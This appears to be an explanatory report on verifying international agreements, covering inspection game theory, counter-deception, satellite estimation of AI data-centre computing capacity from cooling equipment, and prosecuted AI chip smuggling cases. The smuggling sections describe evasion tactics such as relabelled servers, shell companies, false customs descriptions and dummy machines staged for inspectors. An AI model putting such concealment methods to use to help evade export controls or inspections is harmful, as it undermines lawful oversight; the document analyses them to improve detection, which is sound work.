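|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −1, state 0 | Inspector −3, state −6 |
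| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −10, state +4 |

The inspector and the state each have to choose at random, with odds that make the other's two options equally good. If the inspector always visits, the state complies and the visits waste money. If the inspector then stops, the state cheats.

Let p be the chance of a visit. On average, cheating brings the state

−6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 10p,

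which is zero when p is 40 per cent. Let q be the chance that the state cheats. A visit brings the inspector −1 − 2q on average, and staying away brings −10q. The two are equal when q is one in eight. So the inspector visits 40 per cent of the time, the state cheats 12.5 per cent of the time, and the inspector loses 1.25 on average.

The inspector can do better by announcing the probability of a visit in advance and keeping to it. If the state believes that this probability is 41 per cent, cheating loses it 0.1 on average, so it complies. The inspector's average loss is then about 0.41, all of it from the visits. In this strategy, which Avenhaus and colleagues call inspector leadership, the inspector reveals the rate of visits but keeps the dates secret. The promise is hard to keep because once the state complies, every visit finds nothing and somebody will propose cutting the budget.

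If the state's penalty for being caught were 16 instead of 6, visiting 20 per cent of the time would be enough to deter it. But unless the inspector could believably promise to visit that often, the inspector would visit less and the state would still cheat one time in eight, because that rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs.

Concealment changes the result more. If a visit catches cheating with probability d, deterrence requires a visit rate of 0.4 / d. If concealment makes half of all visits miss the cheating, the inspector has to visit 80 per cent of the time. When visits catch less than 40 per cent of violations, even constant visits do not deter this state, and the inspector needs better methods or a heavier penalty.

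Treaties often limit the number of inspections, so inspectors must choose when to use them. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use in two years, the state sees when it happens, and the state gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 1 if caught. Let p be the chance that the inspector visits in the first year. Cheating that year brings the state 1 − 2p on average. Waiting brings it p, because in the second year it can cheat safely if the visit has been used and will comply, gaining nothing, if it has not. The inspector does best by making the two equal, which gives p = 1/3. The inspector therefore saves the visit for the second year two times out of three, because an unused visit can still deter cheating.

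All of these results depend on payoffs that the inspector has to guess. A state that valued a weapon at 100 and the penalty at 6 would cheat unless the chance of being caught exceeded 94 per cent.

### Looking for mismatches

Counter-deception, the detection of an opponent's deceptions, tries to raise the chance of detection, which an inspection game takes as given. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a talk he gave at the CIA in 1993, the physicist R. V. Jones compared an intelligence service to a human head that learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. Jones had spent part of his youth on telephone hoaxes before building up scientific intelligence for Britain's Air Staff during the Second World War.

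Jones described deception as a contest over channels of information. The watcher opens as many as possible, hoping the opponent will fail to block some of them, while the deceiver tries to send consistent false signals through all of them. Jones concluded that the watcher should add channels and make each one more sophisticated, so that a false signal is less likely to match a real one in every detail. For example, if a dummy tank's heating pad fools one thermal picture, hourly pictures may still expose the dummy.

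Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, developed a similar theory. A deceiver has to hide something real and show something false, and Whaley thought no one could do either perfectly. An analyst can therefore look for traces of the real thing and flaws in the imitation. The false track of HMS Defender, for example, looked convincing, but a webcam showed the ship in Odesa.

Whaley compared 46 kinds of detective work and found that nearly all used the same general procedures. He concluded that deception could always be detected in theory and often in practice. The claim about theory is almost impossible to test, because a deception that nobody noticed can always be called detectable. The claim about practice has the same problem as the table of reactions, since undetected deceptions are missing from the sample. Stech and Elsaesser observe in *Midway Revisited* that there are many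 histories of military deception but few of counter-deception.

The rule also produces false alarms, because innocent things can have odd features too. Iraq's rocket tubes were more precise than rockets seemed to need, and CIA analysts treated that mismatch as a sign of centrifuges. Stech and Elsaesser propose that analysts start with several competing hypotheses, including the ordinary explanation, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and pay most attention to evidence that contradicts one. Tanker trucks at an Iraqi depot were consistent with both chemical weapons and routine maintenance, so they should have counted for very little.

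Jones treated scientific experts as one more channel that could fail. British specialists expected the warhead of the German V-2 rocket to weigh 5 to 10 tons, but clues from decrypted German messages helped show that it weighed one ton. Specialists at Porton, Britain's chemical warfare laboratory, dismissed reports of German nerve gas, probably because they had no experience of the substances. Experts made a similar mistake about Iraq when they assumed that nobody would still enrich uranium with calutrons. In each case, the experts judged the opponent by what they would have done themselves.

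### Why independence matters

Suppose a watcher has three methods, and each catches a violation half the time. If the methods fail independently, all three miss a given violation with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so the watcher catches 87.5 per cent of violations. If one countermeasure defeats all three, they miss the same violations and together catch only 50 per cent, the same as one method alone.

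Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that 30 per cent of the time the cheating state uses a cover that defeats all three methods, and that otherwise the methods fail independently. If each method still catches half of all violations, the three together catch about 68 per cent. Adding more methods that the same cover defeats would never raise the figure above 70 per cent. Adding even one mediocre method that the cover does not affect would help more than adding several better methods that it defeats.

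A thick layer of rock defeats cameras, infrared sensors and radar alike, so they are not three independent channels. Customs records, defectors and environmental samples can fail for quite different reasons. In Iraq, a defector described the electromagnetic programme, which satellites had photographed but nobody had understood. Human sources can also depend on one another. If most of the Indian officials who denied a planned test in 1998 knew nothing about it, their denials together provided little more evidence than a single denial would have.

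Extra methods also raise more false alarms. If each of the three independent methods wrongly flags an innocent site 5 per cent of the time, at least one will flag it 14 per cent of the time. If the watcher makes an accusation only when at least two methods agree, false alarms fall below 1 per cent, but detection also falls from 87.5 to 50 per cent. A sensible compromise is to look more closely after one alarm and accuse only after a second.

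### Keeping a proxy secret

The simplest way to preserve a proxy is to keep it secret. That worked for the KH-11 and Rhyolite satellites until somebody sold their secrets. Secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. If 1,000 people know a secret and each has a one in 1,000 chance of betraying it each year, the chance that at least one will betray it in a year is 63 per cent. With 100 people, it is under 10 per cent.

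Rivals can also work out a secret satellite's mission for themselves. The National Reconnaissance Office draft lists the rocket type, the length of the nose cone, preparations at the launch site and rehearsals among the clues. Covault told officials at the White House that if he and a colleague could identify the KH-11 with a pocket calculator, Soviet intelligence could do so with the manual. Some details can still stay secret longer than others. Covault offered to keep quiet for a while about the relay satellites that let the KH-11 send its pictures home immediately, and his magazine did not describe them in full until 1990.

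Secrecy about collection methods keeps the watcher from using its evidence in public. According to the National Security Archive (2007), American officials argued through the 1960s and most of the 1970s about whether to admit to satellite reconnaissance, and some thought more openness would serve several policy aims. President Carter acknowledged the satellites in October 1978, while preparing to defend SALT II in the Senate. A legislature or treaty partner has little reason to trust a conclusion if it cannot examine the method. Secrecy therefore suits a government watching a rival for its own purposes much better than it suits a shared treaty body.

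### Unpredictable timing and costly proxies

Unpredictable timing keeps working after the watched state learns how it is being watched, whereas secrecy about the method does not. Iraq emptied a site at Abu Ghraib when it had notice of an inspection, and inspectors who arrived at Fallujah without notice photographed a convoy there. But moving a satellite uses up its limited fuel, and states resist giving foreigners the right to inspect without notice.

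Continuous watching would remove the need for surprise, but Jones warned that it tires the watchman. His example was the German battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, which slipped out of the French port of Brest in 1942 although the British had been watching them. Similarly, years of ordinary activity at Pokhran had made the last preparations look routine.

The other lasting option is to choose proxies that cost more to hide or fake than the violation is worth. Missile silos are good proxies, as are submarine hulls if the shipyard has no roof. Such proxies tend to be crude, however, because the features a state cannot cheaply alter are usually the large ones. Analysts who count silos, for instance, learn nothing about the warheads inside.

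A proxy that is expensive to escape also gives the watcher time, because the state needs years to rebuild. That time is useful only if the watcher notices the rebuilding. American intelligence failed to notice Iraq's rebuilding for most of a decade.

### New concealment as a signal

When a watched state starts hiding something it used to leave in the open, it reveals that it has learned something. That was how American photo interpreters came to suspect a leak in 1978. Watchers need a long record of what was normal to notice such a change.

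Concealment is weak evidence of a violation, because innocent people cover things too. Suppose a country has 1,000 industrial sites and five are secretly making weapons. In a given year, 40 per cent of the weapons sites and 2 per cent of the others put up new covers. The watcher would see about 22 new covers, two of them at weapons sites. A new cover therefore raises the chance that a site is making weapons from 0.5 to about 9 per cent, which justifies a look with a sharper camera but is far from proof. A deceiver can also exploit the watcher's interest in concealment, as Malinovsky did in 1944 when he defended dummy tanks with real anti-aircraft guns.

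### Acting without exposing the source

Any state that protests reveals something to the accused state about how it found out. During the Second World War, the British often flew a reconnaissance plane where an Axis convoy would see it before they attacked, so that the enemy would blame the plane and not suspect that the British were reading its messages. Governments can now protect a secret source in a similar way by citing commercial images, if these show what the secret ones showed.

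Inspectors can hide a tip by visiting the suspected site as part of a routine round. If a state has 20 similar sites and inspectors regularly visit four chosen at random, any given site would come up by chance in one round out of five, so the state cannot tell whether a tip prompted the visit. The method uses three additional visits, and under a treaty that allowed seven a year, one round of four would use up more than half the year's allowance.

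Allies can share evidence with one trusted person. In December 1943 the British asked for American help against the V-1, a German flying bomb, but the American chiefs of staff suspected that the Germans had invented the threat to draw effort away from the Normandy landings. The chiefs agreed to help if an expert they chose could see all the evidence. They chose the Princeton mathematician H. P. Robertson, who was convinced within an hour that the threat was real. Six months later the Germans began firing V-1s at London. Rivals find it harder to agree on such a person, and an international inspectorate that accepts intelligence from one side has to persuade the other that it is not working for the first.

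## What AI data centres look like from outside

Missile silos remained useful proxies even after both sides knew the other was counting them by satellite, because nobody could cheaply move or disguise one. The nearest equivalent at a large AI computing site is the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the operator has to remove it from the building as fast as the chips produce it.

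If outside air does the work and warms by ΔT as it passes through, the volume of air needed each second is

F = P / (ρ × c × ΔT),

where P is the heat, ρ the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre) and c its heat capacity (about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree). For 133 megawatts (MW) and a rise of 10 degrees, that is about 11,000 cubic metres a second, more than the volume of four Olympic swimming pools. Evaporating water carries off more heat with less air, but 133 MW would still evaporate about 55 litres a second. Either way, the operator needs a lot of large fans in the open air.

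In November 2025 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, opened a public database of AI data centres. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) identifies their chillers as a key reason outsiders can find them. The sites are also very large. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, will need more land than 450 football pitches, enough electricity for the population of Seattle, and about two years of work by a few thousand builders.

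### What stands around the building

The main hall is the least distinctive part. It is a very large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, advises looking at the edges. If only trucks and loading bays surround the building, it is probably a warehouse. Around a data centre, pictures with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better usually show several kinds of equipment:

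- a substation, which in the United States is an open grey lot with transformers and thin steel frames, but in China or the Emirates may be inside a building of its own;
- backup generators, which look like rows of plain containers along the walls;
- gas turbines with round exhaust stacks, if the site makes its own power;
- cooling towers with a few wide fans each, or chillers, which are boxes with many small ones.

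Any of these signs can mislead. The power plant may be many kilometres away, and a substation next door may serve another customer. Designs also vary between companies. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio combines ordinary data centre buildings with weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

### From a picture to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts get from a news story to an estimate of computing capacity. They usually learn of a site from company announcements, the press, social media or other databases. The New York Times, for instance, alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They knew only the county, so they searched free satellite pictures for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. American photo interpreters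 recognised the missile sites in Cuba in the same way, by their standard layout. The analysts also sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were searching for part of Prometheus and came across new Amazon and Microsoft buildings nearby.

They then buy sharper pictures, of 30 centimetres or finer, and identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity. The next formula gives IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself can draw:

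IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights. The analysts estimate the whole site's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence.

The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

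The two overheads cover the other parts of each server and the networking and storage around it. Together they come to about 1.74 for some types of server. The analysts cannot tell from a picture which chips are inside, so unless a company has disclosed them, they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They then convert the total into H100-equivalents.

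The cooling model calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW for one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, from its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The water flow through the towers, as given in a permit, converts to about 212 MW. Epoch AI has had the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Against less direct reference values, such as known chip numbers, the model's results ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of those values, and Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit them. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time.

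The largest published mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the analysts took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW). They noticed the error because that figure was implausible for a building of that size. A similar mistake that produced a believable number would be harder to catch.

Analysts compare several kinds of evidence where they can. For the Abilene data centre, they had six estimates of power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. American law helps because it requires air quality permits for diesel generators, and many local governments publish these online. Elsewhere, such documents are often unavailable.

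### Meta's site at Eagle Mountain

Meta's data centre at Eagle Mountain, Utah, shows what an entry contains. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* gives 133 MW of IT power, 151,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $5.0 billion. Dividing power by computing capacity gives

133,000 kW / 151,000 = 0.88 kW per H100-equivalent.

Nvidia rates the H100 chip at 700 watts, so with the factor of 1.74 each one would need about 1.2 kW of IT power, and a site full of H100s would have only about 109,000 of them. Epoch AI's higher figure therefore assumes a large share of newer chips, which do more calculations per watt. The cost is not separate evidence, because Epoch AI's standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt, multiplied by 133 MW, gives the same $5 billion. An error in the power estimate would carry over into both the capacity and the cost. If the true power were up to 1.4 times higher or lower, the capacity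 would be between 108,000 and 211,000 H100-equivalents.

The pictures of Eagle Mountain also show whether the site is running. Satellite cameras record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. Many of the fans on two buildings had these smears, and there were cars at the entrances.

The ratio of power to computing varies a good deal between sites, as Epoch AI's estimates for five of them in 2026 show.

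| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 MW | 151,000 | 0.88 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |

An analyst who knew a site's power exactly, but not its chips, could still be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of about 1.6. Replacing the chips later can increase the error without changing the outside of the site much. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site's power will rise by two thirds, while its computing capacity will grow to four and a half times its present level. Enforcing an agreement that limited computing capacity would require knowing about such replacements, and satellites would miss most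 of them.

### How much of the world the database covers

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* database began with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide by late 2025. It listed 75 sites in August 2026 and 99 by the end of November, which had a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing on 6 November, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent.

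The capacity missing from Epoch AI's data is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centres under 100 MW attract no press coverage, and together they could hold a lot of chips. Some of the missing capacity may also consist of smuggled chips. But Epoch AI, a small non-profit using mostly public sources, raised its coverage from about 15 to 45 per cent in a year, so a government could probably list the largest sites if their owners were not trying to avoid being listed.

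### When pictures contradicted the builders

Satellite images are already good enough to test what companies say about their data centres. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman and would open it by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists study confirmed that work had begun, using a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement that showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said in a press release that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows part of the site still without foundations, and the steel frame was only approaching completion in August. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". However, the company also moved completion of the first phase to December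 2026, which fits the images much better than its original date.

The second case in the study is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 xAI was allowed 15 temporary gas turbines there, according to the study, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 show 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It was approved for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Satellites could also have counted the turbines in the spring, but campaigners sent the aeroplane because they already suspected a problem, and the site's address was public knowledge.

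Colossus also shows how rough a power estimate can be. Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. The study's author had helped annotate Epoch AI's images, so her favourable view of its method is not independent.

SynMax, which analyses satellite images for the energy industry, applied the same kind of comparison to many projects. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* summarises the result, which the Financial Times published in 2026. About 40 per cent of the American projects were at risk of delay, and some major ones looked likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. Oracle was to equip a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for OpenAI by the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots there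 and signs of building on only one.

OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, the developer of another site, all said their projects were on schedule. In the statements Tom's Hardware quotes, they did not dispute what the images showed or give a completion date. SynMax sells this kind of analysis, and its delay figures are forecasts, but construction executives independently reported shortages of electricians and pipe fitters. One finished building out of ten would also provide only about 140 MW if the buildings have equal capacity, so the Shackelford campus was very unlikely to reach full capacity in 2026.

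### Heat as a sign of use

Rooftop cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, and a thermal image can show whether the site is using it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly.

SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building near Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported start date of October 2025 and a full set of cooling units on its roof. When SynMax flew a drone over it in March 2026, the units were uniformly cold. An analyst who only counted the units would have overestimated the owner's running capacity by 50 MW.

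A drone must fly close to its target, which an inspector of a foreign site could seldom arrange. The best commercial thermal images from orbit come from SatVu, the British company whose first satellite failed in 2023. Its second, launched on 30 March 2026, has the same 3.5-metre resolution, which is fine enough to show a large cooling tower but not the small fans on a chiller. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors that such images will show when a site starts operating, often before the owner announces it, and that monitoring will continue in any weather. The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong because thick cloud blocks infrared.

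SatVu's main example also needs care. In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a site at Rockdale, Texas, and described it as showing "near-real-time activity". The company had no working satellite then, so if the image came from its own satellite, it was about two years old. The site is also a bitcoin mine, and its substations and cooling plant look much like those of an AI data centre in a thermal image.

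### Searching without an address

Epoch AI's analysts normally start with a rumour, a permit or at least the name of a county. Searching a whole country without such a lead is much harder. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, analysts probably could not always recognise even the largest data centres without knowing where to look, and automated detection is still mainly conceptual.

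According to the study, an image classifier (software that sorts pictures into categories) would need many example images to learn to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. Its false alarm rate would matter as much as the number of sites it found. If a region has 50 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 other large industrial buildings, a classifier that finds all 50 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will produce 150 alarms, 100 of them false. Analysts could check 150 sites with sharper images, but a false alarm rate of 10 per cent would leave them with more than 1,000.

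The example uses 10 MW because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about that much, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At 1 MW, enough for about 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre's electricity use is similar to that of a large hospital, a cold store or a big hotel. A limit set that low would cover sites that satellites have little chance of telling apart from ordinary buildings.

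### What is inside, and who uses it

A building's size is not enough to tell whether it runs AI. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the biggest reach 500 MW. They use electricity around the clock, as AI data centres do. According to the 2025 survey of monitoring methods, satellites are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centres from others.

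Some AI data centres lack the usual outward signs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, which Epoch AI expects to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Existing buildings may still stay in service for years.

A data centre is easier to see into while it is being built. Before the roof goes on, pictures of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders have planned. An analyst who starts later can search commercial archives for these pictures, though a satellite may not have photographed the site at the right time.

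A picture cannot show whether the chips in a hall are training a new model or answering users' questions, since both need the same chillers. Ownership is easier to establish from permits, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from others, often on secret terms. At Omaha, Epoch AI matched its cooling estimate to a permit within 1 per cent, but it still labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

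## Chip smuggling and evaded inspections

Satellites cannot show which chips a data centre holds, so a government that wants to limit another country's computing power also has to track chips through sales records, customs papers and inspections. The United States has been trying to do this since 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The response to those restrictions is the first real-world test of how quickly people adapt to monitoring of computing power. Most of those who adapted were traders working for profit, who had to deceive customs officers and auditors rather than satellite analysts.

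The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) tightened its chip export rules in October 2023. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that some of the changes were aimed at evasion. From November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply controlled chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 to confirm that the rule covered Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries.

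### How quickly smuggling began

Governments publish export rules, so the date smugglers learned of them is certain, unlike the date Moscow came to believe the KH-11 manual. The date smugglers reacted is less certain, because the evidence for it comes mostly from accusations.

The earliest case concerns ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. The US Department of Justice alleges that its owners founded it shortly after the licence requirement began and exported chips to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025. If the first export was in October 2022, it came at most 24 days after the requirement began. Prosecutors may have chosen an early date to cover all of the company's activity, so the first shipment could have come later.

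Large smuggling networks took about a year to appear after the first chip export controls in October 2022. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the volume of smuggling was still fairly low but expected it to grow, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The largest scheme prosecutors have described began around October 2023. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Information exposed a widespread trade in July and August 2024, 21 to 22 months after the first controls and about nine months after the second.

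Smugglers may not have needed the whole year to organise. Until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell chips just below the American limits to China, so Chinese buyers had less reason to pay for smuggled ones.

Smugglers responded much faster to the next rule change. In April 2025 Commerce also required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. Prosecutors allege that one network sent $510 million of servers there between late April and mid-May. The networks already existed and only had to increase their shipments, much as the Soviets only had to add the KH-11 to an existing warning system.

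### How the chips were hidden

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to unlawfully divert servers made by an American company, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

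Warehouse workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan" (Bloomberg Tax, *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China*, 2025). Prosecutors in Tampa allege that Janford Realtor bought chips for China although it had never completed a property deal (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). Chinese sellers told reporters that they used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys (CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025).

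The network in the Super Micro case also allegedly deceived two inspections. In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team checked that the servers were still in Southeast Asia. The team recorded 2,107 of them, but prosecutors say the real machines had already gone to China and the defendants had set out dummies that did not work. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), surveillance cameras recorded two brokers moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection that December.

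A serial number is a proxy for a working server and is very easy to fake. Opening the machines would have been a much better test. If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, opening one would have exposed the fraud. If only a tenth were dummies, an inspector who opened 22 servers chosen at random would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Inspectors could also have asked how the buyer was using so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, nearly as much as Meta's Eagle Mountain site has. Running that much hardware would take well over 100 MW, and the cooling equipment for that is visible from orbit. Prosecutors say the buyer had nowhere near enough room to store or use what it ordered. Fake stickers could not explain the absence of a large data centre, though a buyer could claim to have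 spread the machines over many small sites.

### What is alleged and what is proven

American officials said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

| Case | What prosecutors or investigators say | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
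| Gong and Yuan | Conspired to smuggle or illegally export chips | Charged by December 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | Unlicensed exports from October 2022 | Two people charged in 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought through a front company | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one man at large |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Sought chips to send to China through Thailand | Charged, March 2026 |
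| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers entered China | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Suspected diversion of Nvidia chips | Under investigation, no charges announced |

The Texas case is the most firmly established. The US Department of Justice says that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling that took place between October 2024 and May 2025. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) notes that they pleaded guilty, while prosecutors had only charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) likewise reports only accusations about the route through Thailand.

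In the Super Micro case, the broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, and AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported a court filing from the next day. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to. His plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, and no jury has tested the figures. The $2.5 billion is the value of the front company's purchases. The press release gives a value for servers reaching China only in the spring of 2025, when it says $510 million worth arrived.

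### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing capacity. Legal imports and Chinese production supplied roughly 1.2 million, so the smuggled share could be from about a fifth to more than half. Epoch AI combined two calculations, one based on chips that went missing from legitimate sellers and the other on chips for sale in China.

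The first calculation starts with 12 publicly reported cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false accusations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for smuggling that nobody has detected. If S is the amount in known cases that really arrived and r is the share of smuggling that comes to light, the total is

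S / r.

If 150,000 of the 282,000 arrived and 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, the smuggled total is about 188,000. If only 10 per cent comes to light, the total is 1.5 million. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of 25 per cent, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows the rate for chips, which explains most of the width of Epoch AI's range.

Two cases, the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, account for 89 per cent of the list. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the number of Nvidia chips the company imported, at least 136,000, and the number Nvidia counted at the company's sites, about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

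The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reselling banned chips is legal there, so dealers advertise, and reporters found 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers bring in without a dealer. This method would stop working if China told its dealers to keep quiet.

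The calculation based on missing chips gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on dealers gave 700,000. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, which produced a narrower range than either calculation alone. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two calculations have independent errors. Five of the 12 cases are on both lists, and both calculations rely on some of the same newspaper investigations, so the uncertainty is probably greater than the published range implies.

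### Why the CNAS figure is lower

In June 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's total differs mostly because it includes 2025, when Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved about three times as much computing capacity as in 2024, and because it counts H100-equivalents rather than chips, so a newer and faster chip counts for more.

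For 2024 alone, the two medians are close.

| Estimate for 2024 | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 159,000 |

The gap in the second row is larger because Epoch AI assumed that more of the smuggled chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s.

CNAS simulated two smuggling routes, one through shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers and one through front companies that pose as cloud providers and buy in bulk. Epoch AI used part of this model in its dealer-based estimate, so the similar results only weakly confirm each other. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers could advertise the same chips, or a dealer could advertise chips they did not have.

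### Checking where a chip is

CNAS proposed that chip designers let owners prove that their chips are outside China. The simplest check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers after t seconds can be no farther away than

d = 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres.

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, so a chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion can delay a message as much as distance can. The check therefore works best if owners have to show that their chips are nearby and inspectors investigate any chips that fail. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a different machine could reply in its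 place.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool uses reply times and data from the servers to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 and H200, which made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, belong to an earlier generation.

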